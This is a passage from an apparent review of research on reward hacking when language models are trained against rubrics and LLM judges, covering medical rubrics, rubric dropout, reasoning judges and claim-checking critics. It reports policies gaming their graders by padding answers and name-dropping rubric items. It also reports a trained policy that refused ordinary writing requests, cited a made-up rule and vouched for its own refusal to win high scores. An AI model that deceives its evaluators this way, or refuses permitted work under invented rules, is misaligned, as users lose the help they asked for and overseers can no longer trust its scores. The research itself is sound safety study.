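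*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also tested what raises or lowers the medical reward, without any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and had the training judge score them again. Naming a specific item from the rubric without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Recommending a needless, high-risk test changed it by +0.3, and deleting the most important advice changed it by −0.9. A paraphrase that kept the meaning moved it by about a point, so the last two changes are no larger than noise. This is direct evidence for the incentive that Scale inferred from correlations, in which a policy can raise its reward by mentioning rubric items and loses almost none by giving bad advice.

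But *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that the damage comes from adding up the criteria, because a policy that misses the decisive one can make up the points with several easy ones. When the researchers kept every criterion word for word but gave credit for a group of criteria only when an answer met all of them, the score on the physicians' criteria rose from 26.0 to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. Missing criteria can't explain that recovery, since none were added. Making answers 42% shorter recovered only about one point, so length alone wasn't the cause either.

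The two explanations are compatible. Two-thirds of the loss remained under the regrouped reward. According to the paper, no criterion in the medical rubrics prohibited burying the decision under unrequested material, so an expert who applied them perfectly would have had no reason to deduct points for it.

*ConRub-Med* (2026) comes closer to the experiment that Scale did not run. It compared scoring each criterion as met or not met with a version that also subtracts points for incorrect content. The version with penalties produced shorter answers and a higher average on medical tests (51.5 against 49.3). Training rewards were higher without the penalties (about 0.79 against 0.75). The paper considers this a sign of reward hacking, but it is weak evidence because subtracting points tends to lower the reward anyway. The difference in test scores is more relevant and is consistent with Scale's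 explanation, but it is small.

### What a higher HealthBench score was worth

Scale cites rising HealthBench scores as support for the strong judge. When the panel rated the same conversations without a rubric, it reproduced the reversal on a smaller scale, preferring the untrained policy on 57% of those that didn't end in a tie.

Mahmoud and colleagues say the smaller effect is consistent with HealthBench's more balanced criteria, which are 76.1% presence-based and 22.5% absence-based. That balance can't explain the smaller effect in the panel's ratings, because the policy had trained on RubricHub's rubrics, not HealthBench's, and the panel saw neither when it gave those ratings. A likelier reason is that the trained policy's answers to these conversations were only 1.7 times as long as before, compared with 2.8 times on Scale's own questions.

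Length also accounts for much of the gain in the HealthBench score. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), long answers have more chances to meet the benchmark's positive criteria, and developers can use length to raise scores artificially. OpenAI now deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which reverses some rankings. GPT-5.1, whose answers averaged 4,222 characters, falls from 64.2 to 50.9. That puts it below GPT-5.4, whose answers averaged 2,275 characters and whose score falls only from 55.7 to 54.0.

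Newer models show the same effect. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical model whose answers to the hardest HealthBench questions average about 4,100 characters, compared with 1,700 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Calculations from those lengths put the medical model about 3 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol before the adjustment for length and 16 points behind after it.

OpenAI's length deduction removes most of the improvement in Scale's strong-judge policy. Between the checkpoints the researchers compared, the policy's score rose 9.6 points, from 21.2 to 30.8, while its average answer grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. The deduction for that extra length would be 8.2 points, leaving a gain of 1.4. This is a rough estimate, because OpenAI calculated the deduction from its own models at different levels of verbosity, and a small Qwen model might gain more or less from writing more. The deduction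 also takes away credit for useful additions. Still, the estimate suggests that the policy learned to cover more of a typical checklist mainly by writing longer answers.

### The missing physicians

The expert labels tested whether the panel of language models could apply a given criterion. They support the panel's verdicts when it used the rubrics, but not when it judged without them. No physician compared Scale's trained and untrained answers as a whole, so the reversal in medicine depends on language models' opinions of what makes a good medical answer.

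A convincing test of whether doctors prefer the trained policy's answers would need several physicians to judge each pair, because physicians often disagree. In *ClinAlign* (2026), three physicians compared pairs of answers to medical questions, and all three chose the same one in 55.2% of cases, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Physicians also often disagree about single criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that on HealthBench's labeled examples, the average physician scores 0.65 and GPT-4.1 scores 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement with physicians' labels. The test would also have to ask about errors and length separately, since a doctor might reject the trained policy's answers because they are wrong or because they take too long to read.

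## Attempts to repair the checklist

The obvious response to Scale's results is to write a better rubric. Clearer wording might stop a judge from giving undeserved credit, and added criteria might cover what the old rubric missed. In 2026, researchers tried rewording rubrics, making flawed ones harder to exploit, and detecting when a policy starts to exploit them.

### Rewording the criteria

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon, treats a rubric as part of a measuring instrument. Changing a judge's rubric in effect produces a different judge, so the paper tests the two together. Its rubrics each apply to many prompts, whereas Scale's were written for individual questions.

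One approach first derives a rubric from human preferences. A language model reads 1,000 pairs of answers in which people have already picked the better one, and lists 5 to 15 ways the answers in each pair differ. The researchers then merge overlapping criteria. For one dataset, this reduced a pool of 3,151 criteria to 711, from which they selected 20.

Next they audit the rubric. They check whether its criteria are well formed, whether different judges using it agree, whether it helps a judge predict human preferences, and how easily a bad answer can get a high score. The last check is the closest to what happens in training, and it has three steps:

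1. An attacking model reads a criterion and writes 500 answers meant to score well on it while violating its purpose.
2. The judge scores each answer from 0 to 10.
3. A third model, the verifier, labels each answer that scored 7 or more as either an exploit or a genuinely good answer.

The fool rate is the share of all attacks that both score at least 7 and turn out to be exploits. It averaged 46.4% for the rubrics derived from preferences.

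To lower it, a language model proposes edits of seven permitted kinds. These are three of them, paraphrased from the paper's examples:

| Kind of edit | Original criterion | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum score | Rate factual accuracy from 1 to 5 | Give at most 2 if any claim is verifiably false |
| Warning about a known exploit | Shows expertise | Listing terms or paper titles without using them doesn't count |
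| No credit for surface features | Is well organized | Lists and headings that add no content earn nothing |

The researchers kept an edit only if it lowered the fool rate in further tests without noticeably reducing agreement between judges. These edits lowered the fool rate to 36.0%, and it fell for the rubrics from all four datasets. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, barely changed (0.531 to 0.519). Minimizing the fool rate alone lowered it to 29.9% but reduced agreement to 0.488.

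More than a third of attacks still worked after the main repair. Two existing rubric methods had lower fool rates without any repair, at 29.7% and 33.0%. Roy and colleagues explain that a precise criterion gives the attacker a precise target, whereas the criteria with the 29.7% rate were so narrow that they applied to only 3% of prompts in one dataset. But the pattern isn't consistent, because a method that produced only about three broad criteria had the highest rate, 51.7%.

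The verifier also makes mistakes. In a sample of 42 high-scoring answers, it labeled 22 as exploits, and a majority of three human annotators confirmed only 16 of those. The fall in the fool rate is probably real, since it appeared in all four datasets, but its size is uncertain.

A second repair drops criteria that don't reliably favor the answers people preferred. This raised the judges' accuracy in predicting preferences from 65.0% to 68.6%, but they did about as well with no rubric. Their accuracy averaged 68.5% with the repaired rubric and 68.7% with none, excluding one setup in which DeepSeek-V3 often refused to answer without a rubric. The repair seems mainly to have undone the harm caused by the original rubric.

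Most of these edits address judge error, because they tell the judge how to apply an existing criterion. The limit on scores for answers with false claims could also add a penalty that the checklist lacks, but it works only if the judge recognizes the false claim. One of the audit's tests for a well-formed criterion is whether a judge can assess it from the prompt and the answer without outside knowledge. A criterion that requires claims to be true will usually fail that test.

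Roy and colleagues trained no policy, so they can't say whether the edits would hold up against one that keeps finding new exploits.

### Scoring a random part of the rubric

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), also mostly from Scale AI, leave the criteria as written but change which ones count. The name comes from dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training so that it can't depend too heavily on any one part.

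One attempted repair removes a new random 30% or 50% of a rubric's criteria at each training step, always keeping at least three, and computes the reward from the rest. All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same criteria, because GRPO compares the answers with one another.

This could discourage templates, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary to satisfy "well-organized". Suppose that answer A beats its group's average by 4 points because of that one criterion, while answer B beats the average by 1 point on each of four criteria. Under the full rubric, both have a lead of 4. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 2, but A's is always either 4 or 0, while B's is between 1 and 3 about 88% of the time. In general, the variance that dropout adds to an answer's lead is

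f × (1 − f) × (sum of the squared leads on each criterion)

where f is the chance of dropping a criterion. At f = 0.5, this is 4 for A and 1 for B. The noisier signal should slow the learning of A's trick more than the learning of B's broad improvement. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. It also suggests a weakness, since a policy that superficially satisfies many criteria at once has a lead spread out like B's.

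They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and scientific rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the model on questions from other sources. The medical questions came from the hardest part of HealthBench, and the scientific ones from ResearchQA. The table shows the results for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600, and "wrongly credited" is the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini accepted and Claude rejected.

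| Subject | Criteria dropped | Claude's score, best | Claude's score, late | Wrongly credited, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4% |
| Medicine | 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.9% |
| Medicine | 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2% |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3% |
| Science | 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.8% |
| Science | 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5% |

Dropout made little difference to the best score but slowed the decline that followed. In science, the policy trained on full rubrics fell 21.5 points from its best score by step 600, and the one with 50% dropout fell 16.4.

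Stopping training early would have helped more than dropout. Without dropout, the science policy scored 67.5 at its best, near step 200, about ten points above the late average with dropout. A developer who can have a stronger judge grade the policy occasionally should therefore stop near the peak. Dropout is more useful to a developer who can't tell when the peak has passed.

Across the three model sizes and two subjects, 11 of the 12 dropout runs had a higher late score than the run without dropout, and the other tied. But Yang and colleagues ran most setups only once. They ran 50% dropout twice for the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, with late scores of 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The paper's reported gain of 3.0 points comes from the better run. All the medical gains were between 0 and 3 points, so chance could explain many of them. The gains of 6 to 7 points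 for the largest science policy are harder to explain by chance.

Repeated criteria can weaken dropout. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. The researchers therefore also tested a version that groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit. In their six comparisons, this raised the late score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain comes from comparing the later run of each method in the setup with repeated runs. In the earlier runs, ordinary dropout scored higher, 26.2 to 25.1.

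Neither version of dropout can add a criterion that nobody wrote. If the full rubric doesn't penalize invented drug doses, no random subset of it will either. Dropout addresses how the policy exploits existing criteria, including the judge's errors in applying them.

The evaluation could miss the same omissions, because Claude also graded against rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their trained policy had become worse overall when compared without a rubric, but Yang and colleagues report no such comparison. Their closest measure of factual accuracy is a group of HealthBench clinical criteria that also covers completeness and awareness of context. With 50% dropout, the share of these criteria that Claude marked as met rose from 50.2% to 54.1%. But completeness can rise while accuracy falls, as happened with Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy, so this increase doesn't show that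 the answers became more accurate.

### Planting a bias to see how hacking starts

A developer could also try to catch hacking as it begins. Wang and colleagues designed their experiment, which added a bonus for features such as self-praise, to study this. In their setup, CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL), one judge gives the ordinary rubric score and another adds the bonus if it detects the planted feature. The researchers record the two separately, so they can see when the policy starts earning its reward from the bonus.

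They date the start of hacking to the first step at which both the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers that have the feature exceed set thresholds. They repeat this with 12 pairs of thresholds and take the most common result.

An odds ratio over the first 60 steps of training, before any hacking began, measured how closely each planted feature was tied to good answers. The ratio is the odds that a good answer has the feature divided by the odds that a poor answer has it. If 20% of good answers and 30% of poor ones contain self-praise, the ratio is (0.2/0.8)/(0.3/0.7), or about 0.58. A ratio below 1 means that the feature is more common in poor answers.

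| Training task | Planted feature | Odds ratio | Hacking starts at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Following instructions | A particular format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Medicine | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Medicine | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medicine | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |

Within each task, hacking started earlier when the ratio was higher. This is probably because training on the rubric already reinforces features that tend to appear in good answers, so the policy collects the bonus more often. There were only six runs, and two have no starting step to compare because the policy never exploited the bonus. Still, the result suggests looking first for biases toward features that good answers tend to have.

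Hacking usually spread quickly once it started. The exception was the format bonus, perhaps because the format was hard to produce. Qwen3-4B produced the required format only 66% of the time when prompted directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

The damage may not show up on general benchmarks. The policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7 on a test of following instructions, compared with 33.3 for the policy trained without it. But it scored slightly higher (10.5 versus 8.5) on Arena-Hard, a broader test scored by a language model. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model scoring Arena-Hard preferred some of the same features.

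They also built a detector, the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA), a language model that can run code on the training records. It has access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and total rewards, but not the separate bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, proposes a shortcut the policy may have learned, counts how often that shortcut appears at different training steps, and narrows down when it began to spread.

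The best version's estimates were off by 20 steps on average across the six runs. Claude Code, a general coding agent, was off by 33 to 70 steps on average, depending on the model. Simpler monitors that examined each step on its own missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

All six runs contained hacking, so this comparison doesn't show how often the detector would raise a false alarm. Each run also had only one planted bias, while a real judge may have several that interact. The detector doesn't repair the reward, though a developer could use its findings to do so.

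This approach works best on errors by the judge that leave a visible pattern in the text. A policy that gradually invents more facts might leave no such pattern, because a false date looks much like a true one. The experiment's benchmarks covered instruction following, medicine, writing and general helpfulness, but did not measure factual accuracy separately.

### Adding what is missing

Fixing an omission requires a new criterion. One approach is to add a standard set of penalties for known faults. Another is to update the rubric during training, as the policy's new faults appear. Wang and colleagues mention two 2025 projects that they say can help reduce reward hacking. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, by Rezaei and colleagues, derives new criteria during training from comparisons between answers. *DR Tulu* trains a research assistant with rubrics that change over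 time.

Updating the checklist addresses missing criteria more directly than rewording or dropout does. If a policy starts padding its answers, comparing padded answers with concise ones could lead to a criterion against padding. But the person or model comparing the answers has to notice the fault. A model that can't tell an invented dose from a real one, for example, is unlikely to add a criterion against invented doses.

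Each addition also lengthens the list, which can make the judge more lenient. A judge may find that an answer breaks a rule when it checks that rule alone, but find no violation when it checks a longer list that includes it. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues call this multi-rule inconsistency in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*.

In one of their examples, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. The answer says it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks, without recommending a doctor. When Claude Haiku 5.5 checked only the rule against giving regulated advice, it found a violation. When it checked all 57 rules in a set taken from OpenAI's Model Spec, it found none. In another example, an answer urged someone who felt "a bit buzzed" to take over from a drunker driver. GPT-OSS-120B, the model Scale used as its strong training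 judge, found that this broke the rule against encouraging illicit behavior when it checked that rule alone, but not when it checked all 57.

When the judge was inconsistent, it was almost always more lenient about a rule in a list than about the same rule alone. The inconsistency increased with list length for every model that Liao and colleagues tested.

An inconsistent verdict may still be correct. Some rules qualify others, so a judge that sees the whole list may be right to excuse something that one rule seems to prohibit. That doesn't seem to explain the melatonin case, though. In its reasoning about the full list, the judge mentioned that a safety disclaimer might be missing but cited no rule that would excuse the omission.

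The finding may not fully apply to rubrics, because a rubric judge usually has to give a verdict on every criterion, which could make it harder to skip one. If it does apply, the problem is worst for prohibitions, which Scale's rubrics lacked. A lenient judge gives credit to answers that violate a prohibition, so a developer could add the missing ones and find that the judge hardly enforces them.

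Checking each criterion separately would avoid giving the judge a long list but would take many more calls. In Yang and colleagues' medical training, the rubrics averaged about 30 criteria and the judge graded all of them in one call, so the 16 answers to a question took 16 calls. Separate checks would take about 480. A compromise that takes fewer calls would be to check only the few most important prohibitions separately.

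Prompting judges to reason in a structured way did not reliably make them more consistent, but training them further and making the rules clearer did help. Many rules could be clearer. *Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence* had language models apply 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude to 5,000 real-world scenarios. For 20 of the rules, the models disagreed in more than half of the scenarios. An expert might not know how to apply such vague rules either, so the wording is at least partly at fault.

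Adding a criterion such as "contains no false claims" would fill the most important gap in a rubric that ignores accuracy. The criterion is clear enough but unusually hard to apply, because the judge would have to check every claim while grading the rest of the rubric. To test whether a separate check helps, a developer could train one policy with the criterion inside the rubric and another with it graded in its own call, then count the false claims each policy makes. If both policies made as many false claims as before the criterion was added, the likely problem would be the judge's knowledge, which no change to the checklist can fix.

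## Reasoning judges and the policies that deceive them

Thinking before scoring often makes a judge a better grader, as it did for Qwen-3-30B in the tests with false answer keys. But those tests used fixed answers, while a policy in training keeps changing its answers to raise its score. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Yale, tested whether reasoning judges still grade well when a policy is trained against them.

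### Small judges that imitate a large one

Like Gao and colleagues, the researchers treated one model's scores as correct by definition. That model was GPT-OSS-120B, Scale's strong judge, which scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers collected about 164,000 scored answers to general requests and trained small Qwen3 models to give the same scores.

The non-reasoning judges learned to output only the score. The reasoning judges first learned to reproduce GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning along with its score. A round of reinforcement learning then rewarded them for getting close to that score, though this round mainly fixed badly formatted replies.

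Each judge then supplied the reward for training Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B with GRPO, for up to 1,200 steps. GPT-OSS-120B graded the resulting policies on 1,000 new requests. By default, the researchers used 32 GPUs to train a policy and another 32 to run its reasoning judge.

### Similar test scores, opposite results

Before training any policy, Liu and colleagues measured how closely each judge's scores agreed with GPT-OSS-120B's on 738 held-out examples. In the table, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The last column describes how GPT-OSS-120B scored the policies as training went on.

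| Training judge | Agreement | Policies' scores from GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.897 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, no imitation stage | 0.860 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, imitating brief reasoning | 0.799 | Hacking more severe than with medium reasoning |
| 8B, imitating medium reasoning | 0.860 | Better, but below full reasoning on average |
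| 8B, imitating full reasoning | 0.893 | Kept rising |
| 4B, imitating full reasoning | 0.859 | Kept rising |

Nearly all the policies eventually scored close to the maximum with their own training judges. For policies trained with non-reasoning judges, the score from GPT-OSS-120B rose and then fell, as is usual in overoptimization. A larger training judge raised the peak and delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. A penalty for drifting from the starting policy didn't prevent it either, at any of the four strengths tested.

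Agreement on the static test predicted these outcomes poorly. The trained 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, but the policies optimized against it still hacked it. GPT-OSS-120B had written those rubrics separately for each request, and they raised an untrained 14B judge's agreement from 0.42 to 0.61.

Reasoning wasn't enough by itself either. The 8B judge that skipped the imitation stage reasoned before scoring, but its policies failed, unlike those of the 4B judge in the last row, which agreed with GPT-OSS-120B almost exactly as often. The main difference seems to be that the 4B judge had learned to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning. Imitating more of that reasoning also helped. It averaged 43 tokens in the brief version, 200 in the medium one and 982 in the full one.

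### How the policies won

Policies trained with the full-reasoning judges improved slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, when their scores rose sharply. The researchers read the answers and found that the Llama policy trained with the 4B judge had largely stopped doing what users asked.

One user asked for an essay of at least 350 words about habits to change in order to become successful. The policy refused, cited a made-up rule against writing such essays, and added text vouching for its own refusal. GPT-OSS-120B treated the invented rule as real in its reasoning and gave the refusal a 9. The researchers inspected over 100 of the policy's answers and found the same strategy throughout.

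The judging instructions had already said to rate answers crafted to get a high score as very poor. The researchers rewrote the instructions several times to target this strategy, but GPT-OSS-120B still missed it.

A judge that had played no part in training did the same. On Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. In creative writing, the Llama policy scored 89.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5. The only commercial model above it was OpenAI's o3, at 92.4%. The Llama policy did less well on the benchmark's hard prompts, which include software and math problems, scoring 39.1% against o3-mini.

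Liu and colleagues also tried judges that compare answers in pairs, rewarding each answer according to the share of the other answers in its group that it beat. This took about six times as long, so they ran it only on Llama. GPT-OSS-120B again rated the policy less favorably as it trained with the non-reasoning judge, and more favorably as it trained with the reasoning judge. The policy trained with the reasoning judge scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, roughly level with o3 on both. It had learned to invent requirements and present them as the user's. GPT-4.1 tended to accept them, which put the competing answer at a disadvantage.

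Policies that started from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 scored lower on Arena-Hard, so the result depends partly on the starting model. But refusing to write plainly did not make an 8-billion-parameter model a better writer than Gemini 2.5.

### Why the stronger judge missed it

Policies trained with the reasoning judges still hacked the reward, but they found different hacks. A likely explanation is that the non-reasoning judges had weaknesses GPT-OSS-120B didn't share, so it marked down answers that exploited them. The judges trained to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning probably picked up its weaknesses too, so a policy that learned to fool them could also fool GPT-OSS-120B. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits the failure of the judge trained without the imitation stage.

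A high score from a second, stronger judge isn't good evidence of quality when the two judges share a weakness. The experiment looked like a success on every automatic measure, and people had to read the answers to discover that it wasn't. Any study that treats one model's scores as the truth has the same limit, because it can't detect answers that fool that model.

Using a judge from another company should help. GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B both come from OpenAI, and Arena-Hard's other default judge, Gemini 2.5, would have been a more independent check. But it might help less than one would hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers label how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their labels with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

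effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where φ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. It was 0.391, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine gave the same label to 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were right on 90.9% of those. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right on 99.99%.

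Many of these items are ambiguous because Kohli deliberately included ones that people disagreed about, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But the estimate was about the same on a task of picking the better of two answers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that errors were also correlated between language models and a different kind of judge, even with each vendor's higher-tier model, which suggests that changing the type of judge would do little to avoid the problem.

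Those judges were grading answers that nobody had optimized to fool them. Training a policy against judges can make their errors overlap more. In Zhou's experiments on grade-school math, one policy earned a reward only when judges from three model families all accepted its answer. During training, the share of its wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a fourth judge, not used in training, rose from 56% to 85%. The policy's true accuracy did not change.

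### What a judge's test score predicts

Developers usually choose a judge by its accuracy on a benchmark. Malik and colleagues describe a good score on such benchmarks as necessary but not sufficient for successful training.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared Qwen3-14B with RRM-32B, a model trained specifically to reason about which answer is better. Their scores differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. When each model provided the reward for training the same 8-billion-parameter policy, the reward rose in both runs, but the policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

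The difference showed in the judges' stated reasons. Suppose someone writes that their presentation went terribly, and a judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but its stated reason is that the reply has bullet points. A benchmark would count the verdict as correct, but in training the same judge would reward bullet points. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

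Across the judges tested, the share of verdicts that were right for sound reasons had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with the quality of the trained policy, depending on the benchmark. For plain accuracy, the correlation was only 0.22 to 0.38. These figures come from a handful of judges, and Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the reference reasons and graded the judges against them. GPT-OSS-120B did poorly on this measure for such a capable model. On two of the three benchmarks, it gave unsound reasons for 38% and 41% of its correct verdicts.

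A test of a judge can be more informative if it uses the policy's own answers. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small policies on grade-school math against judges that gave a verdict without reasoning or an answer key, in 12 combinations. Judges that were better at telling the starting policy's right answers from its wrong ones were later fooled less deeply (a correlation of −0.69, with a wide margin of error). Even the best of them, Qwen2.5-7B, came to accept about half of the wrong answers, up from about a fifth.

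No combination raised average accuracy on new problems by more than four points at any stage. Rewarding the larger policy for matching the known answers raised its accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judge was the reason that policy didn't improve more. The smaller policy made no clear gain even when rewarded for matching the known answers.

The benchmarks that Lai and colleagues used, like the static test at Meta, consist of answers by models other than the policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on such answers may be misleading if the policy's own answers look very different. Even testing the judge on the starting policy's answers wouldn't have revealed the problem with invented rules at Meta, so developers have to retest the judge as the policy changes.

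### Answering before comparing

When a judge does its reasoning also matters. Zhou told a judge to solve each math problem itself with the policy's answer in view, and the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When the same judge had to write down its own answer first and accept only answers that matched, it accepted 1.2%. Seeing the policy's solution had evidently been influencing the judge's calculations.

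This works only if the judge can solve the problem, as was true of the judges that wrote their own answer keys for Krumdick and colleagues. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested it on a few small programming tasks. One model wrote programs, and a search repeatedly kept those that scored best on visible tests and with the judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Hidden tests showed which programs worked. The table shows how many of the 96 programs in each of two runs scored well but failed the hidden tests.

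| Task | Judge reads the program first | Judge writes its own solution first |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

On the second task, the judge's own solution was wrong, and in one run the search settled on programs that did exactly as well on the hidden tests as that solution. A cheaper judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, let through only 4 bad programs on the first task without any special procedure. Haiku solved that task in all three attempts, while Opus solved it once. The study is small, but it suggests having a judge attempt a task before relying on it to grade others, which costs pennies.

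The method also needs a correct answer to match against, such as a number or a program's output. A biography has no single correct answer because many different versions could be accurate.

### From general quality to factual accuracy

The experiment at Meta measured general quality. The judging instructions included accuracy as one of several considerations, and the researchers never scored it separately. Refusals also contain few factual claims to check. The results therefore don't show whether reasoning judges make policies more or less truthful.

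The problem of shared weaknesses should carry over, however. If the training judge and the evaluating judge both rate the same false claim as true, a policy that learns to repeat that claim will score higher with both. A judge trained to imitate another seems especially likely to share its gaps in knowledge.

Reasoning may help a judge less with facts, because it can't supply a fact the judge never learned. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models as judges with and without reasoning. Reasoning helped most in math and coding, where a judge can check the steps. On knowledge questions the gains were small, and reasoning sometimes made the verdicts worse.

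Reading the policy's reasoning can make a judge less accurate. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026), judges graded short factual answers by Qwen3-8B, of which 23.2% were correct. The table shows how many answers each of three judges passed.

| Judge | Saw only the answer | Also saw the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% | 88.0% |
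| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8% | 35.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% | 18.8% |

The two stronger judges used the reasoning to find mistakes, although Claude also began rejecting more correct answers. But when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and the reasoning, even the stronger judges became more likely to accept wrong answers. A policy trained on their verdicts could gain reward by explaining its false claims more convincingly.

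## Judges given evidence to check against

A search engine, a reference text or an official record can give a judge facts it never learned, which reasoning alone can't do. Tools such as VeriScore already check answers claim by claim against outside evidence, which takes dozens of operations per answer. More recent systems are designed to check fewer claims or to use evidence that developers already have.

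### Checking only the most doubtful claims

In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train two language models against each other. The policy writes an answer, and the critic picks out a claim in it that is likely to be false. An external checker then looks that claim up. If the claim is false, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed.

The method relies on the fact that an answer is entirely correct only if its worst claim is correct. If a critic could always find the worst claim, checking that one claim would be enough to tell whether a biography with 30 claims contains any error. Real critics can miss it, so in the experiments the critic named four claims per biography.

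A critic could also win by naming a false claim that the biography never made. To prevent this, the critic has to give the number of the sentence that contains the claim, and the checker first confirms that the sentence makes it. If it doesn't, the claim counts against the critic. The checker then compares the remaining claims with Wikipedia, using the verification step from FActScore.

The policy wrote ten biographies of each of 120 people. The researchers then trained it with DPO to prefer biographies that passed the critic's checks over those that failed. They trained the critic the same way, to prefer valid accusations that the checker upheld.

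The sixth sentence of one biography calls Amina Wadud the first woman to lead a Friday prayer in a major American mosque. Before training, the critic objected instead to the first sentence, which describes her as a prominent Islamic scholar based in the United States. A checker would presumably confirm that description, so the policy would receive a reward of 1 despite the error about the mosque. After training, the critic objected to the sixth sentence and explained that the prayer took place in a church hall in New York. If the checker agrees, the policy receives 0 and the biography becomes an example of what not to write.

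Neither objection concerns the fourth sentence's claim that Wadud is a professor at the University of Durham. If that claim is also false, the reward is the same, because a biography that fails one check already counts as a bad example. This score is much cruder than factual precision, although a biography with more errors is more likely to fail a check.

### Fewer checks, similar accuracy

Wu and colleagues compared RLAC with two alternatives, also trained with DPO. FactTune-FS, an earlier method, checks every claim with FActScore. ArmoRM is a learned reward model that scores the whole answer without looking anything up. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on 50 new people, with biographies of eight sentences:

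| Training | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Factual precision | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | |
| ArmoRM | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | |
| FactTune-FS | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

RLAC matched FactTune-FS, which uses full checking, with less than a fifth as many checks. RLAC's precision was 2.2 points higher, but that difference may not be meaningful, and FactTune-FS produced slightly more supported claims. In three runs with the smaller Qwen3-4B, precision averaged 83.1% for RLAC and 79.3% for FactTune-FS, each with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points.

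RLAC saves more calls to the checker on longer biographies, because the critic picks four claims whether the biography has four sentences and about 17 claims or eight sentences and about 30. But RLAC also has to train the critic and run it on every biography, and the paper doesn't report how much of the saved computation this offsets.

ArmoRM's poor result is less informative than it looks, because FActScore supplied the training signal for both RLAC and FactTune-FS and also produced the final scores. Any claim that FActScore wrongly accepts would have raised those two policies' scores in training and again in evaluation.

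The method also worked on questions about common medical conditions, where Qwen3-4B was already 90.9% precise before this training. RLAC raised this to 95.5%, compared with 94.5% for FactTune-FS, and made about a seventh as many checks. The topics in both experiments came from Wikipedia, as did the evidence, so neither experiment shows what happens with subjects that Wikipedia barely covers.

### When the checker is wrong, or has nothing to check

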